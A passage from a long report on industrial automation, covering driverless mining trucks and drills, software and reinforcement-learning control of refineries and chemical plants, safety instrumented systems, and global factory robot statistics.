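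AGIBOT calculates the figures itself and uses them only internally, though it hopes to eventually charge customers by the Worken. It has applied to trademark the name, which could stop competitors from using it. A Tsinghua University professor promoted a rival unit, the "Woten", the same month. A shared measure would need a published standard, like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a robot, and someone independent to check the logs.

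### The indicators compared

The indicators are most useful together, because most of their errors differ. Labour hours and the doubling time of machinery output are the most directly relevant to the strong forecasts, and statistics agencies already publish the data for both.

| Indicator | What it captures | What it misses | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stock | Roughly how many factory robots exist | Idle and broken robots, mobile robots, driverless trucks | IFR, yearly |
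| Robot density | Robots relative to the workforce | The work they do; it also jumps when worker counts change | IFR, yearly |
| Robot shipments and production | Early signs of growing supply | Whether anyone uses the robots | Manufacturers, IFR, China's statistics bureau |
| Labour hours per unit | How much human work production needs | Work moved to suppliers; whether AI or better management saved the time | National statistics agencies, by industry |
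| Autonomous share of tonnes | Material handled without people | Light, complex goods; the difference between a conveyor and a robot | Nobody, for whole industries |
| Interventions per operating hour | How much help machines need | Slow or idle machines; how hard the conditions were | A few companies, for tests they choose |
| Planning decisions without approval | Whether software or people direct production | The importance of each decision; approvals that are a formality | Nobody |
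| Doubling time of machinery output | Whether industry is reproducing itself faster | Whether people or machines did the work | Can be calculated from national production statistics |
| Worken | Autonomous work, in human hours | Attendants' time; any independent check | AGIBOT, for selected sites |

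## Driverless trucks, trains and drills in mining

Mining companies have used driverless trucks commercially since 2008, so open-pit mines offer a long record of how automating heavy work affects output, accidents and jobs. At the most advanced mines, trucks run day and night with nobody in the cab. People still blast and load the rock, build the roads and repair the machines. Others monitor the trucks from control rooms that may be over 1,000 kilometres away.

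### One trip from shovel to dump

In an open-pit mine, explosives break up the rock, a shovel loads it, and trucks carry the ore to a crusher and the waste to a dump. The 78 driverless trucks at Roy Hill, an iron-ore mine in Western Australia, had completed 1.2 million round trips by January 2026, according to *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026), a notice from Epiroc, which supplied the system. They had moved 300 million tonnes and driven 7 million kilometres, so they averaged about 250 tonnes and just under six kilometres per round trip.

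The trucks follow a virtual map of the mine. Surveyors record the roads, and a control-room worker called a builder draws them on the map as lanes, turning loops and dumping areas. The builder redraws them as the pit changes shape. Each truck finds its position from satellite signals, and a fixed receiver at the site sends corrections that reduce the error from metres to centimetres.

After a truck dumps its load, dispatch software chooses its next shovel. Suppose one shovel is four minutes away but will be busy with other trucks for nine minutes, and another is idle but ten minutes away. The truck would start loading only a minute later at the idle shovel, so the software sends it there because that shovel would otherwise stay idle.

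The traffic system then reserves the stretch of lane ahead of the truck, called its permission line. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a University of Queensland white paper, describes how the trucks share the road with bulldozers, water carts and pickups that have human drivers. These vehicles broadcast their positions and carry screens that show the permission lines. The truck also scans the road for obstacles with sensors such as lasers and radar. It brakes if something is in its lane or another vehicle's safety zone crosses the lane.

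A shovel operator usually marks where the driverless truck should stop, fills it and sends it off. The operator can work remotely. *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (Li, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) describes one at the Heidaigou coal mine in northern China who works a 700-tonne shovel with a joystick from a control room. Driverless trucks also lose time during loading. A manager at another Chinese coal mine said that the trucks approach the shovel slowly and that signals between the two machines can lag, according to China Daily's *Smart technology makes coal mining safer and more efficient in Shanxi* (2025).

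The loaded truck drives to its dumping point, backs up and raises its bed. If the assignment fails, a controller may have to tip the load remotely. After automation, trucks at one mine still sometimes tipped their loads against a red light because controllers could override the system without checking the signal.

A driverless truck stops if it loses its network connection or slides out of its lane. If the problem does not clear, someone may have to drive out and move the truck manually, which can be dangerous. In December 2019, two trucks at a Western Australian mine lost communication, and two operators went to move them. The trucks had paused in a mode that ends automatically once the road is clear. When the operators' vehicles stopped broadcasting their safety zones, both trucks moved forward. One operator was climbing into a cab, and the other had to step out of the way. Burgess-Limerick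 and colleagues note that every system had worked as designed.

### Fixed rules, learned skills and a closed site

Most of this cycle needs no machine learning. Reserving a lane and braking for an obstacle can follow fixed rules, and choosing a shovel is mainly arithmetic. The first commercial system, sold by the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu in 2008, predates the wide use of today's neural-network methods, as does FANUC's plant.

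Newer Chinese systems rely more on learning. EACON's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), from China's largest supplier of driverless mining systems, mentions a model that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles. The company is moving towards "end-to-end" driving, in which a trained network converts sensor data directly into driving decisions. It also plans to add AI agents to its mine-management software so that dispatching and production management depend less on people. This implies that people still make many of those decisions, so a mine full of autonomous trucks is not AI-directed.

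A driverless vehicle can navigate a mine much more easily than a public road. The routes repeat, and the mining company controls who enters, requires other vehicles to carry transmitters and can rebuild any road the trucks can't handle. The mine loses some production when a truck stops unnecessarily, but there is no motorway traffic behind it.

To get this simplicity, mines may have to redesign haul roads and dumps to stricter standards and keep the whole site connected, because even a short network delay can make trucks shut down as a precaution, according to Evans, in *Australia*. EACON has been loosening these requirements. It says it has cut the minimum road width by more than 20% and run trucks over public 4G networks. One of its sites has several hours of poor satellite positioning every day.

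### How many trucks there are

The market-research firm GlobalData publishes the most detailed count of autonomous mining trucks. The count includes autonomy-ready trucks, which may still have drivers. The 2026 figures come from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), and the trade site Mining Technology reported the earlier ones.

| July | China | Rest of the world | Total |
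|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 562 | 1,518 | 2,080 |
| 2025 | 2,090 | 1,742 | 3,832 |
| 2026 | 3,843 | 1,841 | 5,684 |

The total grew 84% in the first year and 48% in the second, almost entirely because of China. In the rest of the world, growth slowed from 15% to 6%, a rate at which the number of trucks there would double in about 12 years. The manufacturer Caterpillar is aiming for faster growth, of about 20% a year. It had 690 autonomous trucks in operation at the end of 2024 and wants to triple that number by 2030, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025).

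China's growth was probably less sudden than it looks in the table. International Mining reported that the supplier CiDi, in its stock-market listing document, said companies shipped about 800 driverless trucks in China in 2023 alone. GlobalData counted only 562 there in mid-2024, so it had probably missed many and found some of them later.

GlobalData's count may still be missing some vehicles. EACON estimates from its own research that China had about 6,000 in mid-2026, more than half of them running EACON's system. The China National Coal Association counted more than 4,000 driverless vehicles in open-pit coal mines in 2025, up from 88 in 2020, according to an article on LINE Today. That is nearly twice GlobalData's count for July 2025, although the association's figure may be from several months later.

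Forecasts of driverless truck numbers have been both too low and too high. Mining Technology expected close to 5,000 trucks worldwide by the end of 2030, but GlobalData had already counted more than that by July 2026. The Express Tribune reported that the coal association expected 10,000 in China by 2026. EACON estimates that Chinese mines added 1,500 in the first half of 2026, and at that pace they would have about 7,500 by the end of the year.

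Driverless trucks are still a small part of the world's mining fleet. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports GlobalData's estimate that 4.2% of key mining equipment (trucks, surface drills and underground loaders) was autonomous, autonomy-ready or remotely operated, up from less than 1% in 2020. GlobalData was then tracking about 4,000 autonomous trucks and drills at surface mines, which implies a total fleet of at least 95,000 machines. The trucks added by July 2026 would raise the share to about 6%. In Australia, well over 10% of haul trucks were autonomous or autonomy-ready in 2025.

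### Giant trucks in Australia, smaller ones in China

In 2022, Australia had two-thirds of the world's driverless haul trucks. China now has two-thirds of them, and its mines use them differently.

Australia's driverless trucks are mostly very large ones in the iron-ore mines of the Pilbara, a remote region in the north-west. Komatsu (2026) reports that its most common driverless model carries 290 tonnes. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that more than 90% of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks are autonomous. Replacing a driver is particularly valuable there because companies fly many of their workers in and house them at the mine.

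Chinese coal mines use larger numbers of smaller, cheaper trucks. The Yimin mine in Inner Mongolia started running 100 electric trucks in 2025, each carrying 90 tonnes, according to China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025). EACON's largest site has 566 trucks. According to CiDi, driverless trucks cost an average of about 2.5 million yuan in China in 2023, and more than 5 million elsewhere.

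Chinese regulators are also pushing mines to automate for safety reasons. In June 2026, the mine-safety agency issued guidance requiring mines with serious hazards or a record of major accidents to adopt "intelligent" systems. Fast adoption in China therefore doesn't prove that the trucks already pay for themselves. EACON lost 189 million yuan on revenue of 549 million in the first half of 2026, though that was a fifth less than it lost a year earlier.

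The driverless trucks outside China are larger, so they can probably still carry more in total than those in China. Roy Hill's fleet, for example, had moved more than 500 million tonnes by November 2026, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). That was about 200 million tonnes more than its total in January, which works out to about 3 million tonnes per truck per year.

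If every truck in GlobalData's count were used as heavily, and the Chinese trucks carried 90 tonnes a trip, they would move about 10 billion tonnes a year. This estimate is generous because some of the trucks still have drivers. Producers of fossil fuels and critical minerals alone move more than 115 billion tonnes a year, so driverless trucks probably carry less than a tenth of the material that mines move.

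### Trains, drills and underground loaders

Rio Tinto also runs driverless trains between its Pilbara mines and its ports, using a system called AutoHaul. The first delivery, in July 2018, took about 28,000 tonnes of ore 280 kilometres to the port of Cape Lambert. Roy Hill's trucks would need more than 110 average loads to move that much. A train cannot leave its track, so the system mostly has to control speed, respond to signals and detect obstructions at level crossings. Staff oversee Rio Tinto's trains, trucks and drills from one operations centre near Perth airport, over 1,500 kilometres away.

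Before each blast, a drill bores a grid of holes for the explosives. An autonomous drill moves from hole to hole, levels itself and drills to the planned depth. One person can oversee three drills, which keep working through lunch breaks and shift changes. One mine reported a 37% increase in drilling rate, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. The Shanxi mine that China Daily visited reported an increase of about 10% and 60% fewer failures. These are the mines' own figures, and the gap between them suggests that the gain depends a lot on how well a mine ran its drills before automating them.

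The drills follow the boundaries on their map, even when those boundaries are wrong. At one Western Australian mine, someone entered an incorrect boundary, and an autonomous drill crossed a line of cones into an area with human operators. Workers saw it and called the control room, and the drill stopped about 15 metres from another drill.

Underground, loaders scoop up broken rock, carry it along a tunnel and dump it. With most automated loaders, a person fills the bucket by remote control, then the machine drives and dumps by itself. Remote operators get less rock into each bucket than drivers in the cab do, but output is higher because the loader can keep working during blasting and shift changes, when people must leave.

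More than 50 mines have installed such loaders since 2006. Some gave up on them, and others needed several attempts. At Northparkes, an Australian mine, one person could control four loaders but found it exhausting, so the crews settled on three per person. When dust blocked the cameras and scanners, the crews found a way to clean them by dumping water on them, while the designers were still considering cleaning mechanisms.

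### Output and cost

Mining companies typically say autonomous equipment raises productivity by 10% to 30%, according to Robarts. Xataka On's *Data Replacing Humans* cites an estimate by China's coal association that operating costs have fallen by about 8% at mines that use driverless trucks. Neither figure comes from an independent comparison of similar mines, and companies with disappointing results have little reason to publish them.

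Gains of this size are plausible, because they come largely from longer working hours. If a truck with a driver stands idle for two hours of every 12-hour shift and a driverless one runs throughout, the driverless truck works 20% more. A mine could then move the same rock with a sixth fewer trucks. In Binder's calculation, using less capital per tonne speeds up growth, but a mine can make this saving only once, because no truck can work more than 24 hours a day. The shovels must also keep up with the trucks.

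### Accidents

Manufacturers advertise a perfect record. Caterpillar's *Cat® Autonomy Solutions* claims that its trucks have hauled over 11 billion tonnes without a single reported injury.

The mines' own records also show a large improvement in safety. At BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine, haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the company introduced driverless trucks. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at those with drivers. The fall at Jimblebar is too large to dismiss, but the figure compares one mine before and after, so other safety measures may have contributed.

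Most of the remaining accidents involve wet roads or people. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia from 2010 to 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a human driver entered a driverless truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In another ten, a driverless truck lost grip on a wet road. The summaries describe how the system fails, but they don't give the number of hours driven, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

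Water carts appear in both groups. Their drivers spray the roads to keep down dust, but the water can make trucks slide, and several carts have crossed a truck's path. In August 2014, a driverless truck travelling at about 40 km/h hit a water cart after turning into a loop that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. Komatsu now offers autonomous water trucks, which could prevent some of these encounters but could still overwater a road.

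A remote supervisor who is busy with one machine can miss a problem with another, as a 2019 accident in New South Wales showed. A trainee supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers was looking for a fault in one when another reversed into an excavator. It hit the excavator repeatedly for about 14 seconds as it continued toward its programmed position. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The trainee's screens showed the collision only in a small side panel.

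### The work people still do

The table shows how people and machines divide the work at highly automated surface mines. Few mines have all of these machines.

| Job | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Suggest truck routes and schedules | Decide where to dig and how much; update the virtual map |
| Drilling and blasting | Drill the holes | Place and fire the explosives |
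| Loading | Show the truck where to stop | Operate the shovel, from its cab or remotely |
| Hauling | Drive and dump | Supervise, restart and recover trucks |
| Road building | Spray water; push earth under supervision | Build, level and inspect the roads |
| Maintenance | Warn of some faults | Make nearly all the repairs |

Even a mine with a fully driverless fleet would stop almost immediately without people, because nobody would load the trucks. Such a mine has not reached adequacy by Cotra's definition.

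Driving now needs very little labour. A controller interviewed in Western Australia said that one controller and one builder looked after about 25 trucks on average, so two people did the work of 25 drivers. CiDi says one person can monitor around 100 of its trucks, according to Mining Digital's *CiDi Eyes Overseas Expansion for Autonomous Mining*, but Australian controllers also plan the trucks' work, answer calls from the pit and deal with breakdowns. One researcher found controllers who went up to six hours without a break because nobody could relieve them. Mines have struggled to recruit and keep enough controllers.

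So far, total employment has changed little. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force* argues that the net effect on jobs in Australia has been negligible because production kept growing, and cites census data showing minimal change in mining communities. The number of driving jobs replaced is small enough to explain this. A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers to cover every shift, so Australia's 1,024 driverless trucks in 2025 had replaced at most about 4,000 jobs over more than a decade.

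The effect on drivers is clearer. An Australian industry skills body expects the number of truck drivers in mining to fall by more than 10% by 2028. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, many former drivers and drill operators now supervise the machines from a control room, but the company acknowledges that some left instead of retraining.

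## Software control of refineries, chemical plants and other continuous processes

Refineries and chemical plants moved many of their operators into control rooms decades ago, while mining companies have only recently done the same with truck drivers. Material flows through these plants as liquid, gas or powder, so pumps and pipes carry it and nobody has to grasp or lift it. To change the process, an operator or a computer usually changes a numerical setting, such as how far a valve is open. Much of the world's fossil fuel and metal ore goes through such plants.

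In most refineries, chemical plants and other continuous processes, software makes the routine adjustments and people supervise. The chemical company BASF monitors more than 30,000 automatic control loops at its Ludwigshafen site in Germany, according to Shah, Nohr and Patwardhan (2019). Checking each loop for one second would take a person over eight hours.

### Holding a temperature

A control loop consists of a sensor, a valve or motor, and a rule that connects them. The most common rule, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, dates from 1922. For a furnace that heats oil, it sets the opening of the fuel valve, u:

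u = u₀ + K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt

Here e is the target temperature minus the measured one, u₀ is the valve's normal opening, and engineers choose the three K values.

Suppose the target is 350°C, and each extra percentage point of valve opening eventually makes the oil 2°C hotter. Colder oil arrives, which would lower the temperature to 340°C if the valve did not move. With K_P = 1, the proportional term opens the valve by one point for each degree of error. The temperature settles at 346.7°C, where the 3.3-degree error holds the valve 3.3 points further open. The proportional term alone can't close the gap, because with no error it would add no extra fuel. The integral term adds up the error over time, so it keeps opening the valve until the error is gone. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing, so it starts to cut the fuel before a quickly rising temperature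 overshoots.

Each PID loop adjusts one valve to control one measurement, but the loops in a plant disturb each other. For example, more heat in one vessel can raise the pressure in the next. PID control also works poorly when several disturbances happen at once.

### Forecasting the plant's response

Model predictive control coordinates many loops by adjusting their targets. The software uses a model of the plant to forecast the results of different sequences of moves, and picks the best sequence that stays within the limits. For one temperature and one valve, the problem is:

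minimise Σ(yₖ − r)² + λ·Σ(Δuₖ)², subject to yₖ ≤ y_max and u_min ≤ uₖ ≤ u_max

- **yₖ** is the forecast temperature k steps ahead, and **r** is the target.
- **Δuₖ** is the change in the valve opening at each step, and **λ** is a penalty for moving the valve too much.
- **y_max**, **u_min** and **u_max** are the limits on the temperature and the valve.

Suppose the oil is at 340°C and must not exceed 352°C. Each point of valve opening adds 1°C in the first five minutes and another 1°C in the next five. The table compares four plans that all reach the target after 15 minutes, with λ set to zero.

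| Valve change now, then in 5 minutes | Temperature after 5, 10 and 15 minutes | Sum of squared errors | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, 0 | 345, 350, 350 | 25 | Yes |
| +7, −2 | 347, 352, 350 | 13 | Yes |
| +7.5, −2.5 | 347.5, 352.5, 350 | 12.5 | No, too hot |
| +10, −5 | 350, 355, 350 | 25 | No, too hot |

The controller selects moves of +7 and then −2 but makes only the first. Five minutes later, it measures the temperature again and recalculates the whole plan to correct for errors in the model.

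Companies pay for control software because it lets them run plants closer to their limits. If a product must be at least 99% pure and its purity swings by half a point either way, operators have to aim for 99.5%. If the software reduces the swings to a tenth of a point, they can aim for 99.1% and use less energy.

Predictive control became standard in several industries after vendors commercialised it in the early 1980s, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019). *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports several thousand applications by 2003, mostly in refining and chemicals. The technology is a borderline case between automated and autonomous, because nobody specifies its individual moves in advance or approves them, but people choose the targets and limits and usually supply the process model.

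### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and learns which actions work best in each situation. Engineers don't have to write equations for the plant, so the method could suit processes that are too irregular for predictive control.

The drawback of reinforcement learning is that it gives weaker guarantees that a plant will stay within its limits. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the control problem in which the plant only has to stay within its limits with a probability of at least 1 − δ at each step. If δ is 1% and the controller acts every five minutes, the plant could break a limit about three times a day. Many learning methods give even weaker guarantees, since they satisfy the limits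 only on average.

Trial and error on a live plant is also slow and can be dangerous. Companies can train the program on a simulator instead, but it may learn the simulator's errors. Bloor and colleagues find a persistent gap between success in simulations and use in industry. For processes that engineers understand well, they recommend using reinforcement learning to set the targets and proven controllers to keep the plant stable.

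### Two valves in Yokkaichi

In the best-known industrial trial, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa put a learning program in direct control of the valves on a distillation column. The column, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, separates substances with similar boiling points. The program had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt the process by suddenly cooling the column, and existing controllers had worked so poorly that operators set the valves manually.

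According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies first trained the program on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its choices against past and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. The program controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. All the product met the standard, and operators essentially only had to watch.

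The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year before ENEOS formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level, but the companies did not describe a controlled comparison. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that the system is still in routine use and manages just two valves. The trial is good evidence that a learning program can do a difficult job reliably for a long time, though the job was a very small part of running the plant.

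### DeepMind's cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better-controlled test by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind on the cooling systems of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program used neural networks to predict the energy use and temperatures that would result from each of about 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded combinations likely to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

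In each three-month trial, the program and the conventional controller made by the equipment company Trane ran the system on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The system used 9% less energy under the program at one site and 13% less at the other.

These savings may not hold all year. The trials took place between the hot and cool seasons, and the program saved less in hot weather, when the equipment was near full capacity and the program had fewer options. The savings could be larger at an ordinary site, though, because Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand.

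The researchers also found that old operating data was poorly suited to training the neural networks. Because the conventional controller had consistently used many of the same settings, the networks learned to predict energy use without taking the settings into account. New data arrived at only about 300 records a day.

Results elsewhere have been less encouraging. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods on home heating and cooling. The share of people predicted to find the temperature uncomfortable averaged 13.5% with reinforcement learning, 9.9% with predictive control and 7.3% with ordinary controls. A PhD student with no experience of such deployments built each advanced controller, so specialists might have done better.

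### AI in process plants in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa has since gone from controlling two valves to controlling a larger part of a plant. In October 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several learning programs were directly controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant, a process that uses chemicals called amines to wash impurities out of natural gas. Initial results showed a 10–15% cut in amine and steam use, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

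Imubit, an American company that sells AI control software, says more than 100 of its controllers change settings directly. Its customers are in refining, chemicals, cement and minerals, according to Imubit's *Industrial AI is maturing, and exposing the gap between executives and operations*. That number is small compared with the several thousand predictive controllers that industry had by 2003, though other vendors have installed AI controllers too.

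Many newer systems only give advice. In November 2026, Evonik, a German chemical company, described one that its Oxeno subsidiary uses at Marl and Antwerp. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The system recommends efficient settings, and an operator decides whether to use them. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. Evonik is also working with Siemens on systems that would start by advising and later act within fixed safety limits.

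Steel mills and chip factories also use software to adjust production. Bloor and colleagues cite research in which a program learned from a factory's past data, without a simulator, how to keep rolled steel strip flat. Chip factories have long used run-to-run control, in which software uses measurements of finished wafers to adjust the machine's settings for the next ones. Most run-to-run control applies formulas that engineers chose, so it is closer to predictive control than to learning by trial and error.

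Product names are an unreliable guide to how much of this is new. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Jonathan Alexander of the chemical company Albemarle describes pressure on vendors to rebrand existing software as AI to win funding. Albemarle reports saving more than $150 million a year with AI and analytics, much of it from predicting equipment failures and quality problems.

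### Start-ups, faults and bad sensors

Operators do most of their hands-on work when conditions are unusual. Predictive controllers often stay off during start-up because a model fitted to a hot, full column describes a cold, empty one badly. Some plants automate parts of start-up and shutdown with fixed procedures, but people must still confirm that the equipment is ready and deal with anything the procedures don't cover.

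A faulty sensor can make a good controller disrupt the process it controls. If a thermometer reads 10°C too low, a PID loop will overheat the oil by 10°C while the screen shows it on target. An operator might notice the error because fuel use or pressure looks wrong. DeepMind's program learned to compensate for some miscalibrated sensors, but when someone recalibrated a sensor, its readings jumped and no longer matched the training data.

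Software can also respond as designed to a symptom when the underlying cause calls for a different response. Dave Strobhar, a specialist in operator performance, told Chemical Processing about a broken belt on a cooling fan. The rising temperature would have made the predictive controller cut production. The operator realised this, adjusted the controller's model to keep production steady during the repair, and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. In a similar case, another operator could say only that the controller had cut the feed.

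Strobhar says operators lose skill when software runs the plant most of the time, which makes them less useful in the emergencies they are there to handle. An AI adviser could help an inexperienced operator, but only if it explained its advice. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, says operators are obliged to switch off a system whose actions they can't explain, because they are responsible for safety.

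Some companies now want AI to handle the unusual conditions as well. In June 2026, Honeywell demonstrated a system at Borouge's petrochemical plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, that aims to detect and correct abnormal situations before they become serious, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Handling exceptions is part of directing a plant, so this matters more for AI-directed production than another saving in steam. But the demonstration was a proof of concept, and the announcement gave no count of the problems the system had solved or missed.

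Simpler software can also make an operator's job easier. Romania's largest refinery cut its control-system alarms by more than 95%, according to Hydrocarbon Processing (*Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%*, 2026). If the refinery removed only unnecessary alarms, fewer than one in 20 of the original alarms had needed an operator's attention.

### A separate system for emergencies

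To help prevent explosions, hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system in addition to the controller and the operator. This system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants, requires them to be independent enough that a failure of the ordinary controls can't disable them.

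Suppose the ordinary controls would let a vessel overheat dangerously once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. An accident would then happen about once every 10,000 years. This calculation works only if the two failures are independent. If an AI could change the shutdown temperature, or both systems relied on the same thermometer, a single fault could make both fail.

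This separation lets companies try an imperfect AI on a live plant. In Yokkaichi, the companies kept the existing safety functions in place and had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. But a safety system does not prevent waste or poor-quality product, and an AI that kept triggering shutdowns would be useless even if no one was hurt.

Regular retraining creates another difficulty. US rules for plants with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals require companies to review most changes to a process before making them. DeepMind retrained its cooling model every day. A refinery that retrained its control model that often might find it hard to show that it had properly reviewed each version.

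### How many plants let AI act

Surveys show that conventional automation is far more common than direct control by AI. *State of digital in process manufacturing* (2026), from the research firm IoT Analytics, covers 120 senior managers in industries such as chemicals, oil and metals. Of these, 84% reported deploying process automation and 78% advanced process control, which includes predictive control. Few companies had deployed AI, though 38% were exploring AI optimisation, more than were exploring any other technology.

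Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026*, a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, found that 18% used "physical AI" or closed-loop systems, meaning systems that act on the process without waiting for a person. This is the closest figure for AI that acts directly, but it covers all kinds of manufacturing and probably includes robots, so the share for process plants could be quite different.

Schneider Electric, which sells automation equipment, commissioned a survey in which 400 executives rated their companies at an average of 3.52 on a five-level scale of autonomy. Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* reports a claim, based on this survey, that energy and chemical companies already operate at "70% autonomy". The 70% is 3.52 divided by 5, so it does not mean that software makes 70% of the decisions. At level 3, technology controls specific situations and alerts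 people to unexpected events. At level 4, it can correct some problems itself but still needs people for repairs and resets.

### Who sets the goals, and what is left to automate

People still decide what a plant should make and what counts as running it well. They enter the prices the software uses to calculate whether extra output is worth the extra energy, and they set the limits on quality and equipment. Setting limits is difficult. For DeepMind's trials, engineers and building managers had to write down 59 limits on the program's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some combinations left the program with no permitted action, and people had to work out which limits were necessary.

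Process plants need few workers for the tonnage they handle. A hypothetical refinery processing 10 million tonnes of crude oil a year with 1,000 employees would handle 10,000 tonnes per worker, about three times the rough figure for mining. If everyone left during steady operation, the refinery might keep producing for a while, so it is closer than a mine to Cotra's threshold of adequacy. It would still need people to deal with the first serious leak or to restart it after a shutdown.

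Replacing the remaining operators would add little output, because the size of the equipment limits how much a plant can make. Better control can get slightly more from the same equipment. In the earlier example of a one-product economy, a 5% gain would raise the growth rate from 0.81 to 0.85 a year and shorten the doubling time by about two weeks. To double its output, the industry would need roughly twice as many plants, and people still do most of the construction.

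## Factory robots and plants that run without workers

A refinery moves its product through pipes, but a factory has to pick up separate parts, turn them the right way round and fasten them together. Robots have done some of this work since the 1960s, and a few plants now run for hours or weeks with nobody on the production floor. Among plants whose staffing is known, even those with the fewest workers need a few people on site to repair machines, prepare new products or assemble the parts that robots handle badly.

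### Inside a robot cell

A conventional industrial robot works in a cell, a fenced area that holds all the equipment for one job. The cell that welds hinge reinforcements onto the car door described in the first section would contain a fixture, one or two robot arms, a welding gun and a PLC.

The robot does not need to see because the fixture holds every panel in the same place, to within a fraction of a millimetre. Pins pass through holes in the panel, and clamps press it against metal blocks. When sensors on the clamps detect the panel, the PLC starts the robot's program. The arm then moves through a series of points that an engineer recorded earlier. At each point, the gun squeezes the two sheets between copper electrodes and passes a large current through them, which melts a small spot of steel in a fraction of a second.

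The fence protects people, because a conventional arm would hit anyone standing in its path. Opening the gate cuts the power to the motors. Newer "collaborative" robots move more slowly and stop if they touch someone, so they can often work without a fence.

Welding suits this arrangement well. Steel panels are stiff, a weld can usually be a millimetre or two off without harm, and the same motions repeat thousands of times. Painting does too, because the spray gun never touches the car and the fumes are a good reason to keep people out.

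Fitting a cable is much harder. The cable hangs differently each time, so an arm following a recorded path would reach for where the plug was last time. A worker finds the plug by eye, feeds it through a hole and pushes until it clicks. Seat belts twist, and trim clips break if they go in crooked. Much of this work also happens inside the car body, where a large arm has little room.

Precision is not the main difficulty in automating a factory. The New York Times described a solar-panel factory where robots did almost all the precise work, such as stringing the cells together and sealing them under glass. People trimmed off excess material, threaded wires and put in a handful of screws.

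Even the easy jobs need people nearby, because small failure rates add up. If a line has 300 robots and each fails once in every 10,000 cars, the chance that a car gets through without a fault is 0.9999^300, or about 97%. At one car a minute, the line would have a fault about every half hour. For a 90% chance of running an eight-hour night without a fault, each robot could fail only once in about 1.4 million cars.

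A machining cell is far less likely to have a fault overnight. If it has two machines, no more reliable than those robots, and finishes one part every ten minutes, the chance of a fault during the same night is only about 1%. This helps explain why factories began running machine tools unattended long before they tried it with whole assembly lines.

### Five million robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, up 9% from a year earlier. According to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, factories installed 603,000 robots during the year, 11% more than in 2024, compared with 254,000 in 2015. A 9% rise is about 420,000 robots, so the other 180,000 or so new robots replaced ones that the IFR assumes had reached the end of their lives.

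| Country | Installed in 2025 | Share of world | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 59% | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | 6% | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | 6% | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% | −1% |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | 4% | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | 2% | +15% |

Nearly all the growth was in China. Installations elsewhere rose less than 1%, from about 247,000 in 2024 to 249,000 in 2025, calculated by subtracting China from the world totals, including those that Müller gives for 2024. Japan and the European Union, where installations dropped 11%, together installed nearly 16,000 fewer robots than the year before. Annual installations in the United States and India rose by just under 6,000 combined, so most of the increase that offset those falls came from other countries.

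The table below shows which industries bought the robots. The world figures are a year older than the Chinese ones.

| Industry | World, 2024 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 128,900 (24%) | 96,400 (27%) |
| Cars | 126,100 (23%) | 78,900 (22%) |
| Metal and machinery | 88,800 (16%) | 78,700 (22%) |
| Everything else, or unknown | 198,300 (37%) | 100,000 (28%) |

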